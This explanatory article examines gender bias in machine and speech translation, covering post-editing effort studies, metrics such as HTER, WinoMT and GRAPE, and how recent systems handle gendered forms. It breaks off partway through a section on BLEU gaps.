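In September 2026, researchers led by Chandresh Kumar Maurya at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore announced a tool called HGAST, short for Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation. It corrects the output of existing systems that translate English speech into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati, without retraining them. According to Free Press Journal, the tool first estimates the speaker's gender from the voice and then works out which verb form the sentence needs. A constrained language model makes the substitutions, and a final check looks for changes to the meaning, grammar or structure.

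Accuracy for female speakers was up to 98.88 per cent in Hindi and 100 per cent in Marathi, according to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), which is based on a news agency report. These are the best results, and they don't measure how much HGAST improved on the underlying systems. Still, they make it plausible that software could do most of this correcting instead of the speaker.

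The first step is the weak point, because if the tool mistakes a woman with a deep voice for a man, it could change a correct *gayi* to *gaya*. The 2020 paper *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* had already noted that relying only on the voice can be unsuitable for some users. Bansal and colleagues name transgender people and children among them. Fucci and colleagues see a conflict, because systems that pick up gender from the voice treat women better, but using a bodily trait to make automatic decisions about people goes against widely held ethical principles.

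Bansal and colleagues responded with a second version of their system that has three settings. The "auto" setting chooses gendered forms based on the speaker's voice, while "masculine" and "feminine" use the chosen forms whatever the speaker sounds like. With a fixed setting, the system used the chosen gender 88 to 90 per cent of the time. However, its automatic mode was somewhat less accurate than the version without settings, getting 81 per cent of women's words right in Spanish, compared with 87 per cent.

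A setting helps only if the speaker controls the tool. In conversation, the listener may be the one wearing the translating earphones. An English-speaking woman says she has become a student, her Italian listener hears the masculine *diventato*, and she may never find out. Conti and colleagues write that misgendered users have to spend resources on corrections, which is true of someone preparing subtitles or a transcript. In live conversation, speakers usually have no chance to correct the error, so the harm is being misdescribed.

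### Why both defaults fail non-binary people

Changing the default from masculine to feminine would move the extra work from women to men. For non-binary people who use neither form, it would replace one wrong translation with another. Showing both the masculine and feminine versions, or letting the speaker choose between them in the settings, doesn't help them. Bansal and colleagues leave non-binary speakers to future work, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that their two-gender analysis can't cover them.

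Correcting the translation is also harder for non-binary people. A woman who receives *amigo* knows she wants *amiga*, but in many languages a non-binary person has to choose between competing conventions, some unfamiliar to most readers, or reword the sentence to avoid gender.

English has a widely used gender-neutral pronoun, singular "they", and some people use newly coined pronouns such as "xe". *What about “em”?* (Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues, 2023) tested how three commercial systems of the time handled such pronouns when translating from English into Danish, Farsi, French, German and Italian, and from Danish into English. The systems often lost the neutrality, and gender-neutral pronouns also often led to errors in the grammar or meaning of the translation. Commercial systems have changed a lot since, so these results don't show how today's language models would do.

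The *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)* (2026) describe a yearly workshop on the subject for translators, researchers and industry, which also covers the use of large language models.

The effort of producing gender-fair translations has had less attention. Lardelli and Gromann (2023), in *Gender-Fair Post-Editing*, ran what they believed was the first post-editing study of that effort. In July 2022 they used DeepL to translate into German three English news texts of about 150 words each, on non-binary actors and characters in television series. DeepL mistranslated 26 of the 31 phrases in which gender mattered. It misgendered people, used masculine forms for mixed groups and translated singular "they" as a plural.

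Six professional translators then corrected all three texts, using a different strategy for each:

- For the first text they reworded sentences to avoid gender, for instance by turning "non-binary actor and musician" into a phrase meaning "a non-binary person active in acting and music". This took 20 minutes on average, or 7.9 seconds per word.
- For the second they used a character that joins the masculine and feminine forms, as in "Schauspieler:in" for an actor. Most of them preferred an asterisk to the colon. This took 18 minutes, or 7.0 seconds per word.
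- For the third they used a neosystem, an invented fourth gender with its own endings, as in "Schauspielernin". This took 24 minutes, or 9.0 seconds per word.

The differences between the strategies were not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with six translators. Editing time varied far more between translators than between strategies. One translator needed about ten minutes for every text, while two others spent around 35 minutes on the neosystem. Every translator used the neosystem last, on a text that nobody edited with another strategy, so tiredness or the text itself could explain some of the extra time.

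In interviews, most of the translators said the joining characters were easiest, but "doctor" caused trouble because the feminine of *Arzt* is *Ärztin*, which changes the first letter as well as the ending. Several felt overwhelmed by the neosystem, and one had little attention left for the rest of the translation. In the finished translations, 35 per cent of the phrases edited with the neosystem contained at least one mistake. A client paying for this work would get a less reliable text even where the editing took no longer.

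These times can't be compared with the gap between feminine and masculine versions, because they include all the editing, such as improvements to style, and the translators didn't produce an ordinary masculine or feminine version as a baseline. Five of the six thought that post-editing was generally faster and cheaper than translating from scratch, but one found that the gender errors made it just as much work. If that translator's experience is typical of some texts, MT saves no effort on them.

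The study also measured the work of people other than those described. The translators were four women and two men, and Lardelli and Gromann could not recruit a non-binary translator. Someone who uses one of these neosystems every day would probably apply it faster and with fewer mistakes. But that person would also be correcting 26 wrong phrases out of 31 in a text about people like themselves, and the six translators' times don't measure that burden.

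## How much extra effort feminine translations take

The gap between women and men as users depends partly on *F* − *M*, the extra time it takes to correct a text into the feminine. To measure this, Savoldi and colleagues had 88 people correct Google Translate output in a 2024 experiment. On average, the feminine versions took 2.2 times as long as the masculine ones and needed 3.2 times as much editing. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment since, so their method matters a good deal.

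### Few studies involve users

Before running the experiment, the researchers searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of papers on language technology, to see how earlier work had involved people. In April 2024 they found 105 papers on gender in MT, only 24 of which had used people to assess bias. In 18 of these, people evaluated a system's output, and these evaluators were often expert linguists. Five papers surveyed people whom the technology might affect, and one described a community-led project.

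An evaluator who counts the wrong words in a translation still doesn't know how long a user would need to fix them. The five surveys didn't provide this information for women, because they all dealt with non-binary language.

In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues repeated the search and found a modest change. Of 133 papers, 40 involved human evaluation, and 12 of those used surveys. All the surveys were still about non-binary language.

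### Counting edits and timing them

Post-editing effort can be technical (the amount of editing), temporal (the time it takes) or cognitive (the mental work of spotting a problem and deciding what to do about it). Researchers have tried to observe cognitive effort by tracking people's eyes, timing the pauses in their typing or asking them to think aloud. In *Time Is Effort*, a 2025 study of grammar correction, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues treat time as including the other two kinds of effort, since people need time both to think and to type. The 2024 experiment recorded time and edits.

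For the edits it used HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced this measure, which compares a machine translation with a version that a person has corrected:

HTER = 100 × (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / (words in the corrected text)

A shift moves a group of neighbouring words to another place in the sentence and counts as one edit, however many words it moves. Snover and colleagues divided the number of edits by the average length of existing human translations rather than the length of the correction, because "crafty annotators" could otherwise lower their scores by writing long corrections. The simpler version here follows *Sentence-level quality estimation by predicting HTER as a multi-component metric* (2017).

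If a woman gets "Soy un buen amigo" and corrects it to "Soy una buena amiga", she replaces three of the four words, so the HTER is 100 × 3/4 = 75. A man can leave the sentence unchanged, so his HTER is 0. HTER also counts punctuation marks as words, so a full stop at the end would lower her score to 60.

"Human-targeted" means that the corrected version has to come from the machine's own output. Comparing the output with an independent translation would count every legitimate difference in wording as an error. When Snover and colleagues tested this on Arabic–English translations, the output had an edit rate of 49.6 against four independent translations, but only 33.5 against a corrected version of itself.

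HTER doesn't measure how the editor got from one version to the other. Changing the last letter of *amigo* counts the same as replacing the whole word, and someone who tries three wordings gets the same score as someone who types the final one straight away. Editing time reflects some of these differences. In the experiment, the gender gaps in HTER and in time for individual sentences had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match. The automatic score BLEU correlated only weakly with both.

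### How the experiment worked

The researchers wanted to simulate someone who needs a translation of a text about themselves. They ran English sentences through Google Translate and gave the output to editors, with instructions to make the people in it either women or men. The sentences were of three types:

- Ambiguous sentences from MT-GenEval, a test set based on Wikipedia biographies, such as "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor".
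- Unambiguous sentences from the same test set, in pairs that differ only in gender, such as "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore" and "He was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore".
- Ambiguous first-person sentences from MuST-SHE, the test set built from TED talks, such as "I immediately began to doubt myself".

Professional translators edited all three types in Italian and the ambiguous Wikipedia sentences in Spanish and German. A class of Italian high-school students with good English also edited the ambiguous Wikipedia sentences in Italian. Each of the six resulting samples had 250 feminine and 250 masculine versions. Fourteen people worked on each of the four ambiguous Wikipedia samples, and sixteen on each of the other two.

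Each person edited about 15 sentences into the feminine and 15 into the masculine, using Matecat, a free online tool that logs the time spent on each sentence. The researchers varied which gender came first so that tiredness and practice would affect both about equally. Nobody edited the same output into both genders, because the second edit would have been easier. In the ambiguous samples, two people therefore edited each translation, one into each gender. For the unambiguous pairs, Google Translate had translated the "she" and "he" sentences separately, so the editors started from different outputs.

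Having everyone edit both the feminine and masculine versions was a sensible precaution, because HTER depends heavily on who is editing. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised translation, found a difference of more than 10 points between language-technology experts and people from the translation field. That is about as large as the biggest gender gaps in the 2024 experiment. If one group had edited all the feminine versions and another all the masculine ones, the effect of gender could not have been separated from differences between the editors.

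The editors did light post-editing, fixing only what was essential, to limit changes that were purely a matter of taste. The researchers didn't explain the study's purpose beforehand, although the instructions about gender may have given some participants a good idea of it. The paid translators had to stay in an online meeting for the full 50 minutes and received a time-based fee, so they gained nothing by rushing.

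Some of the Italian translators were unpaid volunteers from the European Commission. Several volunteers didn't turn up, had connection problems or didn't finish, so the researchers hired professionals to complete the work. To check that the two groups were comparable, the researchers had both edit the same 125 sentences. The volunteers spent 73 minutes on the feminine versions and 27 on the masculine ones, and the hired translators spent 67 and 26.

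### What the experiment found

The table gives totals for each sample. "F" stands for feminine and "M" for masculine, times are in hours and minutes, and the last two columns show how many of the 250 sentences the editors changed.

| Sample | Time, F | Time, M | HTER, F | HTER, M | Edited, F | Edited, M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, unambiguous Wikipedia | 2:58 | 2:11 | 8.17 | 5.16 | 142 | 83 |
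| Italian, TED talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 8.07 | 3.16 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, ambiguous Wikipedia | 2:38 | 0:57 | 16.51 | 5.47 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, ambiguous Wikipedia | 2:13 | 1:13 | 14.88 | 5.76 | 242 | 93 |
| German, ambiguous Wikipedia | 2:12 | 0:30 | 15.62 | 2.54 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, ambiguous Wikipedia (students) | 2:08 | 0:29 | 13.18 | 1.79 | 242 | 38 |
| Average | 2:27 | 1:08 | 12.74 | 3.98 | 221 | 64 |

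The masculine HTER for German is given here as 2.54, but the published paper prints 5.47. The printed figure is the same as the Italian one two rows higher and is almost certainly a misprint. The paper also reports a column average of 3.98 and a feminine HTER for German 515 per cent higher than the masculine one, and both are correct only if the masculine figure is 2.54.

The paper's introduction describes feminine translation as taking "twice longer and four times the editing operations". The averages in the table support the claim about time but not the one about editing, since the average HTER is 12.74 for feminine versions and 3.98 for masculine ones, a ratio of 3.2. Averaging the six separate ratios gives nearly four for HTER, but 2.7 rather than two for time. A safer summary is that the feminine versions took a little over twice the time and a little over three times the editing.

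In every sample, the feminine versions took more time and more edits, and all the differences were statistically significant. The researchers used bootstrap resampling, which draws many new random samples from the 250 sentences to see how reliably the gap reappears, and the Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between feminine and masculine versions by size and checks whether they lean consistently one way. Both tests normally treat each sentence as a separate observation, but each editor handled about 15 sentences per gender, so the results may look somewhat more certain than they are. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that appeared in all six samples, each with different editors.

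The median HTER for masculine sentences was 0 in all three languages, so editors left at least half of them unchanged. The feminine median for the ambiguous Wikipedia sentences was 14.3 in Italian and German, or one edit for every seven words, and 12.5 in Spanish, or one for every eight.

These numbers are close to what a system that almost always chooses the masculine would produce. In the ambiguous Italian sentences from Wikipedia, about 14 per cent of the words depend on somebody's gender. If Google Translate had put all of them in the masculine and the editors had fixed nothing else, the feminine HTER would have been about 14 and the masculine one 0. The actual gap was 11. In Spanish the gap was 9 out of a possible 12, and in German 13 out of 15. The calculation is rough because the counts of gendered words come from human translations that may be worded differently, but it suggests that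 masculine defaults account for nearly all of the gap.

### Many small corrections

The feminine versions took longer because more sentences needed editing. Dividing the total time by the number of edited sentences gives about 40 seconds for a feminine sentence and 64 for a masculine one. This makes sense if editors usually changed masculine sentences because the translation was awkward or inaccurate, which takes more thought to fix than a word's ending.

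On average, feminine translations take 79 minutes longer to correct than masculine ones for 250 sentences, or 19 seconds longer per sentence. For a biography of ten sentences, a woman would spend about six minutes on corrections and a man just under three. If each translated a text like this every working day, she would spend about an hour more per month on corrections than he would.

These figures leave out part of the work. The researchers counted the time for any sentence that needed no editing as zero, even though somebody had to read it and decide it was fine. Vadehra and colleagues found that deciding whether a sentence needs correcting was among the biggest influences on editing time, at least for English grammar. Because editors left far more masculine sentences unchanged, counting these sentences as zero removes far more reading time from the masculine totals.

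The ratio of 2.2 between feminine and masculine editing times covers only sentences that people changed, so the ratio for the whole job is probably lower. If reading a sentence and leaving it alone took ten seconds, which is an invented figure, counting that time would raise the masculine average from 68 minutes to 99 and the feminine average from 147 to 152. The feminine versions would then take about 1.5 times as long, and the gap would shrink from 79 minutes to 53. Leaving out this reading time doesn't affect HTER or the number of edited sentences, so the gap itself is real.

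### How much a "she" in the source helps

The gap was smallest for the unambiguous sentences, where the feminine versions took 36 per cent more time and had a 58 per cent higher HTER. Google Translate could use words like "she" and "herself" to choose the right forms, and it evidently often did. These sentences had the most gendered words of any sample, nearly five each. If the system had used masculine forms for all the women, the gap in HTER could have reached 18 points, but it was only 3.

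The cues didn't remove the gap, though. Editors changed 142 of the feminine sentences and 83 of the masculine ones, although the English sentences in each pair were identical apart from gender. Ambiguity doesn't excuse the 59 additional feminine sentences that needed editing, because the English here indicated the person's gender. In the ambiguous samples it didn't, so a developer could reasonably say that Google Translate had to choose something.

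The gap for the TED talks was in between, at 4.9 points. The talks contain fewer gendered words, about 1.6 per sentence compared with 2.4 in the ambiguous Italian sentences from Wikipedia, and their sentences are longer, which lowers HTER further. The Wikipedia sentences also mention many occupations, which the researchers note are especially prone to bias.

### Why the students' gap looks so large

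The feminine versions took the students 4.3 times as long as the masculine ones and had an HTER 7.4 times as high. For professionals working on the same Italian sentences, the ratios were 2.8 and 3.0. The researchers write that the gender gap was significantly wider for the students.

In absolute terms, the extra effort was nearly the same for students and professionals. The feminine versions took both groups about an hour and forty minutes longer than the masculine ones. The difference in HTER was 11.4 points for the students and 11.0 for the professionals, and the students edited 242 feminine sentences and the professionals 243. The ratios differ because the students did so little other editing. Savoldi and colleagues observed that the students mostly looked for gendered words in the Italian and left the rest alone, probably because their English was weaker and they had no experience of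 post-editing.

One sentence described the film-maker Seidelman as an adjunct professor "overseeing students' thesis films". Google Translate rendered "overseeing" clumsily as *supervisionando*. A professional reworded this in both the feminine and masculine versions. A student kept *supervisionando* in both and changed only the gendered words in the feminine one.

Ratios are a poor guide when the masculine figure is close to zero. With "Soy un buen amigo", the feminine HTER is 75 and the masculine HTER is 0, so the ratio is undefined. Ratios also exaggerate the difference between volunteers and paid professionals. The volunteers' feminine HTER was 6.0 times their masculine one and the paid translators' was 3.6 times theirs, but the gaps between feminine and masculine HTER in the two groups were within a point of each other.

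German is similar, with a time ratio of 4.3, as high as the students'. The researchers found fewer changes unrelated to gender in the German edits, which suggests that the translators were happier with the output. When a system gets better at everything except gender, the ratio of feminine to masculine effort rises, even if feminine translations need no more correction than before.

### When everyone in the text becomes a woman

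The instructions applied to every person whose gender the English left open, so the feminine versions took more editing than a real biography would. Seidelman's sentence also mentions her students. In the student editor's feminine version, *professore* became *professoressa*, and *degli studenti* ("of the students") became *delle studentesse*, as if the whole class were women. Only the first of these three word changes concerned Seidelman. A woman translating her own biography would normally leave *degli studenti* as it was, because the masculine plural can cover a mixed group, as in Spanish.

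It is hard to say how much this adds overall. MT-GenEval provides a feminine and a masculine human translation of each sentence, but some translations changed only the main person's gender. To match the editing task, a linguist had to revise these translations for 40 of the 250 Italian sentences, 28 of the German and 15 of the Spanish. Other sentences may have mentioned additional people without needing revision. Still, most sentences were probably about one person, and the problem seems too small to explain gaps of this size.

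The TED sentences are probably closer to the situation of the woman with the biography, since they contain first-person references to the speaker. The feminine versions of these sentences took about 1.8 times as long to correct as the masculine ones.

### Ordinary texts have fewer gendered words

Every sentence in the experiment contained at least one word that depended on somebody's gender. For the TED sample, the researchers also dropped sentences in which Google Translate produced none of the gendered words found in the human translation. Biographies and CVs may contain such words almost as often, but tenancy agreements and recipes don't.

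Savoldi and colleagues reply that their findings would not change with other texts, because the bias would still be there, only harder to detect. They add that their sentences contain as many gendered words as the standard tests of gender bias, which use the same data. They are right about the effort of correcting each masculine default, which is the same wherever it occurs, but not about the headline ratios.

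If only one sentence in ten mentioned a person whose gender matters, and the others needed as much editing as the average masculine sentence in the experiment, the feminine version would take about 12 per cent longer, instead of more than twice as long. A woman translating a long report with her name on the first page might not notice the difference.

### Professionals in place of ordinary users

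The researchers chose professional translators because less experienced people might overlook words that needed changing, which would have made the results harder to interpret. Most people who use Google Translate are not translators, and the researchers argue that their estimates are conservative because people with weaker language skills would probably suffer more.

The students are the only test of this in the experiment, and they were faster than the professionals. But they were working into Italian, their native language. It is not known whether a woman translating her biography into a language she barely knows would spend longer on it or leave the errors in.

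Users probably miss many errors. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that clumsy language reduces people's trust in a translation more than wrong meaning does. "Soy un buen amigo" is fluent Spanish, so a user who judges by fluency would have no reason to suspect it. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that ordinary users often check a translation by translating it back into their own language. That wouldn't reveal the wrong gender, because "Soy un buen amigo" and "Soy una buena amiga" both come back as "I am a good friend".

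The editors also knew which gender each sentence needed. This is realistic for someone writing about herself, but less so for an office worker translating a stranger's CV, who first has to find out the stranger's gender. The experiment leaves out that step, which could take longer than the editing.

About 77 per cent of the professional translators were women. The researchers didn't balance the sample or compare the results by the translators' gender, arguing that feminine and masculine forms are equally standard parts of the language. They also cite earlier work that found no evidence that translators' gender affects how they translate gender. Their decision seems reasonable for a study that compares texts rather than users.

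### What the experiment left out

The researchers spent their budget on participants and languages and tested only one MT system, Google Translate. They justify this by noting that it is among the most widely used and that earlier comparisons found little variation in gender bias between commercial systems. MT also handles all three target languages well. In a language with poorer translations, editors would have more to fix in both the feminine and masculine versions, and the experiment can't show how that would affect the difference between them.

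The researchers left out ChatGPT and similar models because translators and the public mostly used dedicated translation systems at the time, which their participants confirmed. A user could ask a chatbot for a feminine translation, but the researchers considered this unrealistic because she would first have to know about the problem.

They also limited the experiment to feminine and masculine forms. Non-binary forms are not standardised in Italian, Spanish or German, and some editors would have known them better than others, so the time spent working out unfamiliar forms would have been mixed up with the time spent correcting the system's bias. This concern is fair, given how overwhelmed some of the professionals in Lardelli and Gromann's study felt when they had to use an invented set of endings. But the experiment therefore offers no estimate for people who need non-binary forms, who may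 have the most to correct.

### Newer systems

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with systems from 2025 or 2026 and published the results. The programme of GITT's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026), a natural place for such a study, doesn't list one. Some researchers have begun to measure how useful translation is to people, as *Ouvia* (2026) does for speech translation in real conversations, but usefulness is a different question from how long a feminine version takes to produce.

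Tests without users suggest that the gap has probably shrunk in some systems but not disappeared. Manna and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to follow requests, reduced the masculine default. Rescigno and colleagues still found too many masculine forms in English–Italian translations by two openly available models, including TowerLLM, a language model adapted for translation. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues described a consensus that both commercial and open language models still default to the masculine.

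None of these results can be converted into minutes. If a new system chose the masculine half as often, a woman would have fewer words to change, but she would still have to read every sentence to find them. The way people make corrections has changed less than the translation systems have. In a paper for the 2026 workshop, Michal Měchura, who develops a tool for rewriting biased translations, writes that users of most post-editing software still have to change a person's gender by hand.

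## What automatic scores show about gender gaps in translation

Timing people while they correct translations is slow and expensive, so researchers have studied gender gaps in the systems of 2025 and 2026 almost entirely through automatic tests, which they can easily rerun on each new model. Some tests check whether a translation gives a person the right gender. Others count how often a system chooses the masculine when the source doesn't specify gender, or compare the overall quality of feminine and masculine versions. These scores may not predict how much correcting is left for users.

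### Whether the gender is right

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, a test that researchers still use and adapt. Each of its 3,888 English sentences identifies people by their roles and includes a pronoun that refers to one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" has to refer to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should use *la doctora*. The pronoun is feminine in 1,822 sentences, masculine in 1,826 and neutral in 240. About half of the gendered sentences fit the stereotype for the job, and the rest go against it.

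The scoring needs no human translation. The system translates all the sentences, a word-alignment program finds the Spanish word that corresponds to "doctor", and a grammar analyser determines whether that word is masculine or feminine. The main score is

accuracy = job titles with the right gender / all job titles.

In 2019, Google Translate's accuracy ranged from 38 per cent in Russian to 64 per cent in French, and nearly every system in the study did better with men than with women. When the researchers added "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's, Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1 to 63.5 per cent, so a stereotyped adjective evidently helped in many cases where the pronoun had not.

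Accuracy can make a biased system look better than it is. A system that made every job title masculine would score 47 per cent, because it would be right about all the men. Manna and colleagues therefore also score the sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A pair counts as correct only if the translation makes the librarian a woman in the first sentence and a man in the second. A system that always used the masculine would score 0 on this measure, and one that chose genders at random would score about 25.

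They tested three related models on English–Italian translation. Llama 2 is a general language model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on multilingual and translated text, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation tasks. All three date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards. The table also includes mBART, an older, dedicated translation model, for comparison.

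| Model | Women right (%) | Men right (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.3 | 80.8 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 22.6 | 78.4 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 52.0 | 72.9 | 36.7 |
| mBART | 46.5 | 83.2 | 38.5 |

Instruction tuning cut the gap between men and women from 56 points to 21. Women's scores rose by 29 points, and men's fell by more than 5. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because WinoMT counts a job title as an error whenever the software can't determine its gender. This happened with 12.8 per cent of TowerInstruct's job titles, compared with 10.3 per cent of TowerBase's.

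The choice of score also affects which model looks better. On overall accuracy, mBART beats TowerInstruct by 60.9 to 58.6 per cent, and it is slightly ahead on pairs too. A woman who needs feminine forms would still do better with TowerInstruct. (The overall figures work out only if none of the 240 neutral sentences counts as right, so even a system that made no mistakes with women or men would stop at 94 per cent.)

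About three-quarters of the pairs that Llama 2 and TowerBase got right involved jobs associated with women. This pattern fits a masculine default, in which models can use the masculine form for any job but use the feminine mainly for jobs stereotyped as female. Neither model ever produced *la meccanica* for a female mechanic. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men.

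Manna and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight the other words in a text as they produce each new one. In one part of the network, the weight on "she" during the translation of the job title was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. The larger increase came with the translation training, which didn't improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning led the model to use a signal it had already learned to detect. The measurements can't confirm this, because they cover only pairs that the models translated correctly, and a high attention weight doesn't prove that the pronoun caused the choice.

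### Errors in the scoring itself

The software that identifies the gender also makes mistakes. In the 2019 study, its labels matched human labels 87 per cent of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time. One difficulty is Italian *l'assistente* ("the assistant"), which has the same form for women and men.

In the 2026 GITT proceedings, Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove compared this software with a language model, Qwen3-8B, on Italian translations of 500 WinoMT sentences. The two matched the human labels about equally well. The older software often gave no label, while the language model tended to label words masculine or feminine even when the same form is used for both genders.

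Deniz Albayrak's *WinoTR*, a Turkish version of the test in the same proceedings, recorded a job title as masculine when every method of matching the Turkish and translated words failed. Albayrak acknowledges that this may slightly inflate the share of masculine translations. Such errors matter little when the scores for women and men are 50 points apart, but they make a two-point difference between systems hard to trust.

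### Sentences that people actually said

WinoMT's sentences follow templates and don't read much like a biography or a letter. MuST-SHE, the test set of sentences from TED talks, is more natural. Each sentence has contrastive references, which are two versions of a human translation that differ only in their gendered words. A program looks for those words in the machine translation and calculates two scores:

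coverage = gendered words found in either form / gendered words in the reference

gender accuracy = words found in the right form / words found in either form

Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli (2023), in *Good, but not always Fair*, applied these scores to translations that Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT produced in November 2022. When women spoke about themselves and the English didn't reveal their gender, Google Translate's Italian used the right gender form only 9.2 per cent of the time. DeepL did best, with 36.7 per cent.

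Those systems have changed since, but the scores still leave out words that appear in neither the expected masculine nor the expected feminine form. Nearly half of the verbs the program looked for appeared in neither. In one sentence, a woman talks about "what I brought". The reference has the feminine *mi sono portata*, but DeepL wrote *ho portato*, which a man and a woman would both say. This is a success for the woman, who would have nothing to correct, but gender accuracy leaves the word out of the calculation.

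For ConGA, Rescigno and colleagues had a linguist label people's gender in English sentences from the same collection and in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. When the English showed that a person was a woman and the Italian marked her gender, TowerInstruct was right 104 times and wrong 8 times, while mBART was right 88 times and wrong 25 times. Together, the two models made 2 mistakes about men in 340 cases.

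TowerInstruct therefore got 93 per cent of these women right, compared with 52 per cent on WinoMT. The ConGA figure leaves out words with no marked gender, which WinoMT would count as errors. WinoMT is also harder by design, since each sentence includes a second person whom the system could confuse with the first, and half the jobs go against the stereotype. Its scores are useful for comparing models, but they probably exaggerate how often a system ignores a clear "she" in ordinary text.

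In the ConGA study, Rescigno and colleagues report F1, a summary score that combines precision (the share of a system's masculine or feminine forms that match the English label) with recall (the share of the labelled men or women whose gender the system reproduced). Every masculine form for a person of unknown gender counts against masculine precision, so the more often a system defaults to the masculine, the worse its F1 for men becomes. This makes TowerInstruct seem to treat women slightly better than men, with an F1 of 41.3 per cent for women and 38.3 for men. Recall is low for both genders partly because Italian usually drops subject pronouns, so many people in the English have no gendered word in the translation.

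### The newest general models

The most recent models in these tests appear in *A Chinese Challenge Set to Assess Gender Bias in Automated Translation*, by Xu, Mendes and Hsu, also in the GITT proceedings. In February and March 2026 they had eight systems translate Chinese sentences into European Portuguese, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Google Translate and DeepL. They built the sentences by putting 45 job titles into eleven patterns. Written Chinese has different characters for "he" and "she", but its job titles don't show gender.

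When the Chinese text had the word "female" directly before the job title, all eight systems used the feminine every time. Accuracy was generally lower when the gender cue was a pronoun further from the title. In sentences like "I recently got acquainted with a dentist, and she is very meticulous", DeepL used the feminine for only 11 of the 45 jobs. Google Translate also leaned strongly towards the masculine in complex sentences. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 were nearly as accurate with "she" as with "he".

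This is real progress for texts that make a person's gender clear, at least in short sentences with one pronoun and one job. It doesn't help a woman who types "I am a good friend", because the sentence doesn't indicate her gender.

### What systems choose when the source is silent

If the English says only "they", neither Italian gender is an error, so accuracy has no meaning. Manna and colleagues measure what they call prior bias, a model's gender preference without a cue, by calculating

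masculine share = masculine titles / (masculine titles + feminine titles).

When "they" replaced "he" or "she" in WinoMT sentences, Llama 2 and TowerBase translated about 85 per cent of job titles as masculine. TowerInstruct, which is instruction-tuned, did so for 75 per cent.

The linguist labelled 909 of the 1,559 mentions of people in the English ConGA sentences as ambiguous. Where the Italian marked a gender for such a person, TowerInstruct used the masculine 215 times and the feminine 35 times, and mBART used the masculine 221 times and the feminine 29 times. Occasionally a translation used both genders for the same person. TowerInstruct translated "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice" with the feminine *asciutta* ("dry") and the masculine *bravo* ("nice").

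TowerInstruct's masculine share was 75 per cent in one study and 86 per cent in the other. The sentences tested probably explain much of the difference. WinoMT includes many nurses, housekeepers and hairdressers, and stereotypes about these jobs pull some translations towards the feminine. In TED talks, many of the ambiguous people are "I" or "you", so stereotypes have less influence. A figure for prior bias therefore depends on the sentences used, and the figure for job titles may understate how often a model uses masculine forms for a woman writing about herself.

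The Chinese test also included a sentence with no gender cue, "I recently got acquainted with a(n) [job]". Each system translated 35 to 42 of the 45 job titles as masculine. According to American figures, women hold more than 60 per cent of the posts in 15 of these jobs, so a system that followed the workforce would have used the feminine far more often. Even the systems that handled "she" well in the other sentences kept a strong masculine default here.

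### Comparing the default with the workforce

With their Basque test WinoMTeus, Murillo and colleagues compare translations with the actual share of women and men in each job rather than with an even split, using July 2025 figures from the Basque public employment service. Basque has no gendered pronouns, so the "he" and "she" versions of many WinoMT sentences became identical. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,827 sentences remained. Fifteen systems translated them into Spanish, and fourteen of those systems also translated them into French.

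The comparison uses a measure called GRAPE. For masculine forms it is, in essence,

GRAPE-M = (masculine share in the translations / men's share of the job) − 1.

A value of 0 means that the translations match the workforce, and a value of 1 means that masculine forms are twice as common as men are. For housekeepers, 96.5 per cent of whom are women, the score across all the systems was 23.4 in Spanish. This works out at masculine forms in roughly 85 per cent of the translations, for a job in which men are 3.5 per cent of the workforce. (The conversion is only approximate, since the published score for cashiers would give slightly more than 100 per cent.)

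Some scores are very high partly because the formula divides by the share of men, which can be tiny. Vocabulary can also affect scores. Tailors have the second-highest score, but Stanovsky and colleagues note that Spanish *sastre* ("tailor") has no separate feminine form. Neither point changes the finding that all the systems overused the masculine. Nurse was the only occupation that several of them usually translated as feminine.

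Murillo and colleagues also checked whether systems use more feminine forms for jobs with more women. For Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5 (the highest of all), 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A system can have a high correlation and still use too few feminine forms. If it used them for 2 per cent of engineers and 15 per cent of housekeepers, it would follow the pattern of the labour market but still translate most housekeepers as masculine.

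### Whether overall quality differs

BLEU measures overlap by counting the words and short word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. With contrastive references, researchers can score the same output twice and subtract:

BLEU gap = BLEU against feminine references − BLEU against masculine references.

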